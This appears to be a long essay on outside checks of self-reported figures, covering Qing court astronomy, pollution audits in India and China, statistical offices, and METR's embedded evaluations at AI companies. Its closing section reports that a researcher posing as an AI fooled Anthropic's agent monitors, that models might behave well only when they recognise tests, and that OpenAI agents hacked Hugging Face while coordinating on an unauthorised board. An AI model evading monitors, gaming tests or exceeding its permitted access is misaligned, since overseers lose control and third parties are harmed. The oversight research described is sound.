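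The length of the shadow is the height of the pole multiplied by the tangent of *z*, the angle between the noon sun and the point directly overhead. In winter, *z* is the latitude plus the sun's angular distance south of the celestial equator. Beijing is at about 40° north, and in late December the sun is about 23.3° south, so *z* is about 63.3° and the shadow is almost exactly twice as long as the pole. With a pole one metre high, an error of one degree in *z* would put the prediction off by about nine centimetres, which an official who knew no astronomy could measure with a ruler.

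This made the test hard to manipulate. Verbiest had to commit to a number before noon, and he couldn't change the sun's position. Changing the gnomon also kept him from reusing a length he had measured earlier. The officials learned the result the same day, whereas modern historians have to recompute ancient skies to check a Han report.

The test was narrow, though. It showed that Verbiest knew the latitude of Beijing and the sun's position, but not whether he could predict an eclipse or the movements of Mars. He had also proposed the test himself, so he presumably expected to pass. Kangxi then had Verbiest examine Wu's calendars for errors. Kangxi also set up a committee, which held further tests in 1669, including some of positions in the sky, before it recommended putting Verbiest in charge of the calendar.

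### Questions the tests left open

A correct prediction showed who could calculate, but not whether the prince's burial had been unlucky, what an eclipse meant for the emperor, or whether Christianity was seditious. Jesuits disagreed among themselves about some of these questions. Yang attacked Schall for allowing a burial at the wrong time, but Magalhães had denounced Schall to Rome in 1649 for choosing auspicious times for official rituals at all. Magalhães considered the practice superstition and thought a priest should not take part in it.

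The test also depended on someone powerful wanting to hold it. Verbiest or Schall could have predicted the length of a shadow just as well in 1665, when the five Christian astronomers were about to be executed, but the regents did not much want a result that would help the Jesuits. Kangxi had more to gain. Jami suggests that he used astronomical questions to try out his power. In June 1669, two months after Verbiest took over Wu's post, Kangxi had Oboi arrested. Verbiest then brought charges against Yang, including that Oboi had favoured him. Yang was sentenced and then pardoned, as Schall had been.

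The emperor's motives may have affected some of the evidence, though not the length of the shadows. When the committee recommended Verbiest, Kangxi sent it back to explain why it wanted to overturn a verdict only four years old. The committee asked officials who had risen under Yang, and they supported Verbiest on the calendar. By then they could probably tell which answer the emperor wanted, so their siding against Yang is less convincing than it would normally be.

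The most detailed account of the December tests is the letter Magalhães sent to his fellow Jesuits a few days later. He took part in the events but was openly partisan. He calls Yang "the Adversary" and Wu "the Moor", and writes that the whole court saw Yang's recent stroke as the judgement of the Christian God. Cullen thinks Magalhães hoped to edify and encourage his readers, but finds that other sources do not contradict the letter where they cover the same events. That supports Magalhães's basic story of the tests more than his claims about his enemies' characters and motives.

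Later writers also took sides. Jesuits told the story as one of religious persecution, while Chinese scholars under the Qing remembered Yang as a defender of morality. Both versions mostly left out the Muslim astronomers until Huang wrote about them in the 1990s. Wu's methods came from Persia and he was fighting for his job, but without the Muslim astronomers the case looks like a contest between European science and Chinese tradition.

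Missionaries held Verbiest's position for more than a century. Like Schall after 1657, they were now in charge of the calendar, and any challenger would have to prove their office wrong.

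## Pollution auditors and automatic monitors in India and China

Officials at the Qing court could check Verbiest's predictions with a ruler. Factory emissions are almost as easy to check, because a second team can sample the same chimney or drain a few days after the first. Researchers in India used such repeat samples to measure how inaccurate official reports were, and researchers in China compared official readings with satellite data. In both countries, they also saw what happened when the government changed who took the readings or how it received the figures.

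### Auditors hired by the factories

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by outsiders, on top of inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policies, reports that nobody involved thought the audits worked.

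The plants chose and paid their own auditors. In terms of Tirole's three-party model, the agent hired the supervisor, which added a weakness to the hierarchy. The court had set some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

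The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

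### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed an audit by a private firm around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

In the treatment group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within two weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. An auditor who falsified the readings at one plant had an 80% chance of escaping a back-check. If the checks were independent, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants had an 11% chance of escaping all of them (0.8¹⁰).

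In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges also back-checked some control plants near the end of the second year. Auditors there did not expect these checks, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups.

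### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just under the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
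| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with a randomly assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show this bunching. They would have if it had an innocent cause, whether plants were spending just enough on filters to stay legal or the government had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Clean plants gained nothing from being reported as barely legal. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a passing figure than to measure a very low one. The Song astronomers who copied planetary positions from tables saved themselves work in much the same way.

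Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the treatment group than at plants in the control group. The same firm reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid it, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

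Actual pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which hides this difference. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

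The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator was most likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

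The new arrangement did not solve the problem of missing reports. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants in the control group were among them.

### Which parts of the package mattered

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without back-checks would let auditors keep the extra money and write the same reports. Back-checks would deter little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. A regulator that adopts only one of these measures can't count on getting the same results.

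Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group fell during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump in the control group. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful.

The jump after the switch to accuracy pay is weaker evidence than the main result, because all treatment plants switched at the same time. The researchers also showed auditors how the formula would have scored their first-year readings, and the number of audit firms working in the treatment group rose from 18 to 27. The feedback or the new firms could explain part of the jump.

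The formula also had a possible loophole. It averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants, so overstating one pollutant could cancel out understating another.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. They then needed the High Court's permission, and the reform began only in January 2015. J-PAL explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant. The regulator still planned to assign auditors at random for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

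On-site back-checks had still not started in 2019, when 3ie reviewed the reform. Officials examined the audit reports but did not send anyone to repeat the measurements. 3ie does not list accuracy pay among the changes. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held back the checks.

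Without back-checks, nobody can tell whether the 80% drop in false reports has lasted. In 2022, India's national audit office (CAG) reviewed the scheme in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its report on air pollution in Gujarat. It examined audit reports on 26 industrial units and found data that did not match the regulator's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. It also objected that the public could not see the reports, and concluded that the "very purpose" of the scheme was defeated. The review did not test random assignment, and the mismatches may reflect emissions that changed from day to day. The chapter also records that the state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018 even though its workload was growing, which could help explain the missing back-checks.

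In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment part of India's national rules for environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and require auditors to keep project information confidential. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, so a captured official could overrule an honest auditor. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

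### China's switch to automatic monitors

In China, local governments measured their own air, and the central government used the results when it decided which local officials to promote. Before 2012, local environmental offices reported their figures without outside validation. An office could write down a lower number than it had measured or leave out the dirtiest days. Leaving out days was especially easy because a monthly average needed only five days of readings, so the average could be far too low even if every reading in it was true.

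Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent it readings in real time. A monthly average now needed 27 days of data, and the system raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to test the old figures. They had data from 654 stations in 123 cities and knew when each city switched. There was no reason for pollution to change suddenly on that date, so a sudden change in the readings would suggest that the earlier ones were wrong. They estimated the trends before and after the switch and measured the gap between them on the day of the switch, adjusting for weather and season.

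The comparison used PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, because the stations kept the same equipment and method for measuring it. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, so real pollution probably had not changed.

The researchers describe this as a 35% increase, but they calculate the percentage from the average after the switch, 99.5 micrograms. Where the true level was 99.5, the old system would have reported about 64.5. The old figures were therefore about a third too low, and the new figure was about 54% higher than the old one.

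According to the official yearly figures, the air got worse in 2012 and 2013, but satellite data showed a gradual improvement. A local government that started reporting honestly could therefore look as if it had let pollution rise.

In a 2020 version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues tested 74 cities separately and found statistically significant underreporting in 33. If all 74 had reported honestly, chance would have produced about two such results. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. After the switch to automatic monitors, people searched online much more often for face masks and air filters, but the government was publicising air pollution at the same time, so better data may not have been the only reason.

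### Cotton, water and contracts

Automatic reporting made it harder to change a figure after the machine had recorded it, but officials could still interfere with the air going into the machine. In one such case, in the city of Xi'an, the monitoring station was under direct state control and a company from another city maintained it. When the station moved to a new site in February 2016, a local official got hold of the key and memorised the password, according to a summary of the judgment on the legal database InforMEA.

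Over the following month, he stuffed cotton into the air samplers 12 times, and three subordinates did so another 12 times. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xian Air Pollution Readings* (2018) quotes his testimony that the director of the district's environmental bureau had told them "to do whatever it takes" to lower the readings. The scheme came to light because the national monitoring body found the data suspicious, as Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reported at the time. A court sentenced seven people to prison.

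Another common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which reduces dust in the air. After one such case, the environment ministry admitted that officials who interfered with stations faced no effective punishment (Li 2018, *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*).

The ministry had already tried to keep local governments away from the stations. From 2016 it paid six private firms to run nearly all of the national stations. Each firm won contracts for two of 12 groups of cities, usually spread over several distant provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely.

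In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025) found that many cities formed such ties anyway by offering the firms other work. A city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to give a contract to the firm running its own stations, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. Most of the contracts were for additional monitoring stations in less urban areas and industrial zones. The increase came from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

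After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its national stations fell by about 3% to 5%, while satellite estimates did not change. The city also became less likely to penalise factories near the stations for air pollution, relative to factories farther away. Fisman and colleagues conclude that cities were buying lenient readings, possibly without any explicit agreement.

They did not observe any tampering. Cities chose when to sign the contracts, and satellite estimates are much less precise than ground readings. But if firms had won the contracts only because the city had come to know them, it would be hard to explain why reported pollution fell and the satellite estimates did not. The effect is much smaller than the gap that automation exposed, although the two studies measured somewhat different things.

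The central government paid the firms to run the stations, just as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat, but this did not make the firms independent of cities that could offer them other contracts. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the ministry could have banned such contracts, but warn that this might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat remedies suit fields where a second measurement is cheap and there are many similar auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. More than 30 audit firms took part in the market each year, so random assignment was practical. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first spend a lot of time learning about a client, as in financial auditing. An AI evaluator who must learn how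 a company's systems work is in a similar position.

A second team can easily rerun some standard AI tests and compare the scores if the company gives it the same model and settings. Such back-checks could catch an evaluator who misreported the results. Some proposals would also pay AI verifiers from pooled funds. But as the Chinese contracts show, a pool would do little good if the verifiers also hoped to sell consulting to the companies they assessed.

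Other AI risks can't be measured directly, as emissions from a chimney can. Two teams can agree on how a model behaved in a test and both be wrong about what it will do in a situation neither has tried. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An unannounced visit could expose this, but a model that can recognise tests might behave well in unannounced ones too.

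Accuracy pay is even harder to transfer because it requires a true value to compare reports with. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the only available comparison may be another evaluator's judgement. Paying evaluators to match that judgement would reward them for guessing what the other evaluator thinks, as Prendergast's yes-men guess what their boss thinks.

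## Statistical offices punished for their figures

A national statistical office measures prices, jobs and public debt for a government that people judge by those figures, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured private factories for a regulator. The government usually appoints the head of the office and pays the staff, so the office is in much the same position as a court astronomer. Unlike the astronomer, it publishes its reports, and lenders, employers and voters rely on them.

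A government that dislikes a figure can falsify it or attack the people who produced it. Argentina's government did both from 2007. Greece prosecuted a chief statistician whose figures the European Union had accepted. In the United States, the president dismissed a chief statistician without evidence of wrongdoing on her part.

### Argentina's inflation figures

A low inflation figure made the Argentine government's policies look better and reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government tried to identify the shops that the national statistics institute, INDEC, sampled for its price index. A government that knows the sampled shops can press them to hold down a few prices, and even an honest survey will then produce a low figure. Chinese officials similarly sprayed water near air sensors to lower pollution readings.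 In early 2007 the Argentine government took control of INDEC and removed staff, including Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index.

The economist Alberto Cavallo built a replacement for the lost index from prices on supermarket websites, which a computer program could collect every day. On his website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), he explains that he used two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires and the methods INDEC had followed before 2007, so a change of formula couldn't explain any gap between his index and the official one. Because INDEC's old methods were public, outsiders could check its figures even after the government had taken it over.

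Official inflation averaged 8.5% a year between 2007 and 2011, while Cavallo's online index rose by an average of 20.1% a year. Over four years, prices would rise by 39% at the official rate and by 108% at the online one. A worker whose pay followed the official index would have lost a third of their purchasing power, measured by the online index.

To test whether online supermarket prices simply rise faster than other prices, *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) applied the same approach to the largest supermarket in each of five countries. The online index stayed close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and diverged from it only in Argentina. The exact size of the Argentine gap is less certain, because supermarket prices don't cover rent, bus fares or electricity. The abstract also puts the online rate at nearly three times the official one, whereas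 the averages above give a ratio of about 2.4.

The government fined statisticians who published figures that contradicted INDEC's, according to Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment*. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates. Cavallo ran his project from Massachusetts, where an Argentine fine was little threat.

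The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and requires its members to supply accurate data, acted slowly. According to its *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016), the IMF found Argentina in breach of its obligations in July 2011, more than four years after the takeover, issued a statement of concern in September 2012, and censured the country on 1 February 2013. Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reported that the IMF had never before censured a member for such a breach. Argentina risked losing its voting rights.

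Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, called the censure a "double standard". In the Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method*, his ministry points out that many countries have changed how they measure prices. But when an office changes its methods openly, everyone can see how much the change lowers the result. Lorenzino promised a new index by the end of 2013, but Cavallo dates the deception from 2007 to 2015, so it continued for about two years after the IMF's censure. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government came to power and rebuilt the statistics.

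### Night lights and reported growth

Researchers can detect false inflation figures by collecting prices online, but they can't measure economic growth that way. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite images of lights at night, which a statistical office can't edit. When an economy grows, people usually light more streets, homes and workplaces.

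Martinez measured how reported growth and night lights moved together in democracies with reliable data, then compared autocracies with this baseline. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported a larger increase in gross domestic product (GDP). From the difference, he estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grew by 5% would report 6.75%. After 20 years of this, its official GDP would be 39% larger than its actual GDP.

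Autocracies may also differ from democracies in ways that affect lighting. In an early version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that differences in industry, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification did not explain the gap. The gap was wider when governments had more to gain from exaggerating, such as in years of low growth and before elections. It also widened after a country became ineligible for foreign aid, and so no longer had a reason to look poor. Differences in lighting alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

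In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which outsiders can check. A country's trading partners keep their own records of the same goods. Autocracies mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside the government measures. Argentina's government, by contrast, falsified a figure that any shopper could check, and was caught quickly.

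The 35% is an average for many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular government lied in a particular year. It is also correct only if the democracies reported honestly. If they exaggerated a little too, autocracies exaggerated by more than 35%.

### Greece's deficit and the man who revised it

Greece's estimate of its 2009 budget deficit rose each time officials revised it.

| Date of estimate | 2009 deficit, share of GDP |
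|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7% |
| October 2009 | 12.5% |
| April 2010 | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | 15.4% |

In 2010 Greece turned its statistical service into an independent authority, ELSTAT, and appointed Andreas Georgiou as its president. ELSTAT sent the November figure to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which accepted it. According to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, Georgiou's critics then accused him of inflating the deficit and so forcing needlessly harsh austerity on Greece.

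The timing and size of Georgiou's revision don't fit this accusation well. Greece agreed to its first rescue loans, and the spending cuts attached to them, in May 2010, before he took office. His revision added 1.8 percentage points to the reported deficit, while earlier revisions had added almost 10. The higher figure may have contributed to later cuts, but it could still be correct.

A Greek appeals council cleared Georgiou three times of falsifying the deficit, Greek Reporter noted in 2019. The Supreme Court reversed the first two decisions, and the courts closed the case for good only after the third.

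Prosecutors had more success with a charge about procedure. Georgiou had refused to let ELSTAT's board vote on the deficit figures before he sent them to Eurostat. Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case* reports that in 2016 a court acquitted him of violating his duty, but in 2017 another court convicted him and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. In a story carried by Courthouse News, his lawyer compared this to being charged over a fatal car crash and convicted of not renewing a driving licence.

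A board vote can stop a dishonest president from publishing invented figures, but it also lets members reject a true figure because they dislike its consequences. How much the government spent is a matter of fact, which a majority can't change. The European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of the office sole responsibility for methods and for the content of releases. The International Statistical Institute (ISI 2025) argues that Georgiou was following this rule when he refused the vote. A back-check like those in Gujarat would guard against a dishonest president without giving anyone a veto, and Eurostat's review came close to being such a check.

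In a separate lawsuit, an appeals court found Georgiou liable for "simple slander", which in Greek law at the time covered true statements that damage someone's reputation. The American Statistical Association protested the ruling in *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021). The Supreme Court annulled it in May 2023, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023).

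In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023) found that his criminal trial had been unfair, because Greece's Supreme Court had not examined his request to seek a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice and had given no reasons. The judgment did not address the deficit, but it let him ask for the case to be reopened. The Supreme Court annulled his conviction in September 2026, as the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*.

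Investigators had opened the case in September 2011. Even a statistician who was sure the courts would eventually clear him might hesitate to correct a figure if it meant 15 years of legal trouble.

### The American jobs report of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures by a total of 258,000 jobs, from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. The bureau called these revisions "larger than normal" (quoted in the blog Calculated Risk, *July Employment Report*, 2025).

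President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

The revisions had ordinary explanations. The bureau estimates employment from a survey of employers, many of whom answer late, and adjusts the results for the season. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) attributes the revisions to seasonal adjustment and low response rates. The revisions totaled 258,000 jobs, less than 0.2% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the US. Edgeworth Economics' *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report* puts the margin of error of a monthly change at plus or minus 162,500 jobs, more than twice the July gain.

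The accusation is also odd because, for two months, the first estimates had made the economy look stronger than it was. An official who wanted to embarrass the president would have had little reason to publish them.

A revision is evidence that an office is still checking its work, but to someone who distrusts the office it can look like an admission of wrongdoing. China's cities faced a similar problem when honest monitoring made their air look dirtier. An office could avoid this trouble by no longer revising its figures, which would make them look steadier but leave them less accurate.

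### The bureau since the dismissal

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto had worked at the bureau since 2015. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that no evidence of manipulation has emerged.

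The bureau has kept publishing bad news. On the day of Matsumoto's confirmation, it reported a loss of 23,000 jobs in July and cut the May and June figures by 103,000, according to PBS News' *What the July jobs report reveals about the strength of the economy* (2026). These were the largest revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. In December it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and cut the figures for the previous two months by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

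This is good evidence against crude falsification, but a small bias would be much harder to detect. Suppose someone added 20,000 jobs to the figure every month, and outsiders ran a second survey with the same margin of error. If the errors in different months were independent, the outsiders would need about 11 years of data for the average gap between the surveys to be statistically significant. The bureau's yearly comparison with employers' tax records is a stronger check, because those records cover nearly every job, but a small bias would still be far harder to prove than a gap as wide as Argentina's.

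The bureau has also lost some of its ability to measure, which can make its figures less reliable even if nobody lies. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has shrunk the sample for its consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown stopped it from collecting data for October 2025, so for the first time it could not publish a monthly unemployment rate. The dismissal did not cause all of this. Mutikani notes that the bureau was short of money under both parties, and that the administration had disbanded its outside advisory boards before it dismissed McEntarfer.

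### Which protections held

A release calendar sets the date and hour of each figure in advance, so nobody can hold back a bad one until after an election. The Bureau of Labor Statistics links to its calendar from its *Newsroom* page. Because the calendar had fixed the date, the July 2026 job losses came out a few hours before the Senate voted on Matsumoto. A cautious official who was free to choose the date might have waited until after the vote.

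A publication calendar also makes suppression visible, because people notice when a scheduled figure is missing. When the United States published no unemployment rate for October 2025, people could see the gap and knew that the government shutdown had caused it. Historians can't tell whether an Assyrian astrologer who didn't report an eclipse hid it or never saw it.

Limits on advance access worked less well. The government gets some figures before the public does and could use the time to press for changes or prepare a distraction. According to Newsday, White House economic officials receive the jobs report the afternoon before its release and sign agreements to keep it confidential. Federal policy also bars officials from commenting until 30 minutes after publication. On the evening of 8 January 2026, Trump posted a chart that included figures from the next morning's report. He told reporters,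 "When people give me things, I post them."

The leak revealed little, because revisions to earlier months made it impossible to work out the December figure from the chart. The White House called it inadvertent and said it was "reviewing protocols" (Roytburg, 2026, *White House says it’s ‘reviewing protocols’ after Trump seemingly violated federal policy*). Early disclosure can lead to fines or even prison, but former commissioner Erica Groshen told reporters that past offenders had usually been treated leniently. The rule depends on the executive branch punishing its own members, so it has little force against the president.

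A fixed term failed to protect McEntarfer for the same reason. US law gives the commissioner a four-year term but lets the president end it early, and she had served about a year and a half when she was dismissed. Such a term protects a commissioner from being quietly replaced after an election, but not from a president willing to dismiss someone in public.

Outside validation by Eurostat kept Greece's deficit figure in the official record through all of Georgiou's trials, but Eurostat could not stop a Greek prosecutor from charging him.

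### What punishment does to later figures

Falsified figures mislead people immediately. An attack on an honest office does not change the current figures, but people may stop believing them, and the next statistician has a reason to soften the next report. In an extreme case mentioned in the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's study, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. Historians think the replacement census of 1939 overstated the population.

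The two kinds of damage can also follow one another. In Argentina, the government removed the statisticians before the false figures appeared, so outsiders who wait for proof of falsification may act too late. But a dismissal doesn't prove that falsification will follow. In the United States, career staff seem to have prevented it so far. At his confirmation hearing, Matsumoto said that he would be the bureau's only political appointee and that career staff would approve any change to its methods.

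That safeguard depends on the staff being hard to dismiss. The administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, which unions say would make it easier to replace them with loyalists. Groshen argues that statisticians don't make policy, even though their numbers affect it, and fears that the government will reclassify them anyway.

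## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike a statistical office, which collects its own data and publishes on a date announced in advance, evaluators studying what happens inside an AI company have to ask the company for data and often need its permission to publish what they learn. In 2026, staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the premises of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

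In *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. METR's staff saw far more than most outsiders do, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove material from the published report. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about anything the companies removed.

### From testing models to examining companies

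Evaluators have usually tested AI models from outside. The company gives them access to a nearly finished model over the internet, and they set it tasks and record what it does. METR (2026) still worked partly this way when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days, and it ran a few tests of its own. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

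Such tests can't show how a company uses its unreleased models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed one in August 2026, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. The tests also can't show whether a company's staff would notice a model misbehaving. To find out, outside testers need the company's documents and systems.

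METR began by reviewing documents. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the argument in both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out. But a reviewer of a company's argument mainly checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may never hear of evidence the company did not mention.

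In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The first result was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start to operate without permission.

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. The test required access to the monitors, so nobody could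 have run it from outside.

In May, METR (2026) published a much more critical review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the risk from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

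METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It published one review of the report it had received and another of Anthropic's planned corrected version, and recommended that readers use the first review. Publishing both let Anthropic correct its mistakes while keeping them on the public record.

The February report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of it in earlier work, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

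### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI did not know about it at the time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later asked two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate.

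In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They published the 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account. They state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation had a narrow scope. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, although they give the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end on 13 July, and only OpenAI's own account covered the following days. The investigators set out to understand how the agents had behaved, not whether OpenAI's staff should have noticed sooner, which is a more embarrassing question for the company.

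Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, defends the report as an example of how evaluators should publish. She writes, in a personal capacity, that someone who reads the report carefully can interpret the events about as well as she can. The investigators did not publish their code or prompts, but they described their methods. This openness let readers check the investigators' interpretation of the evidence, but readers could not examine events outside the agreed dates.

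Anthropic had two security incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes them to poor operational security and to the company's models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic planned to have METR review both incidents.

### The September pledges

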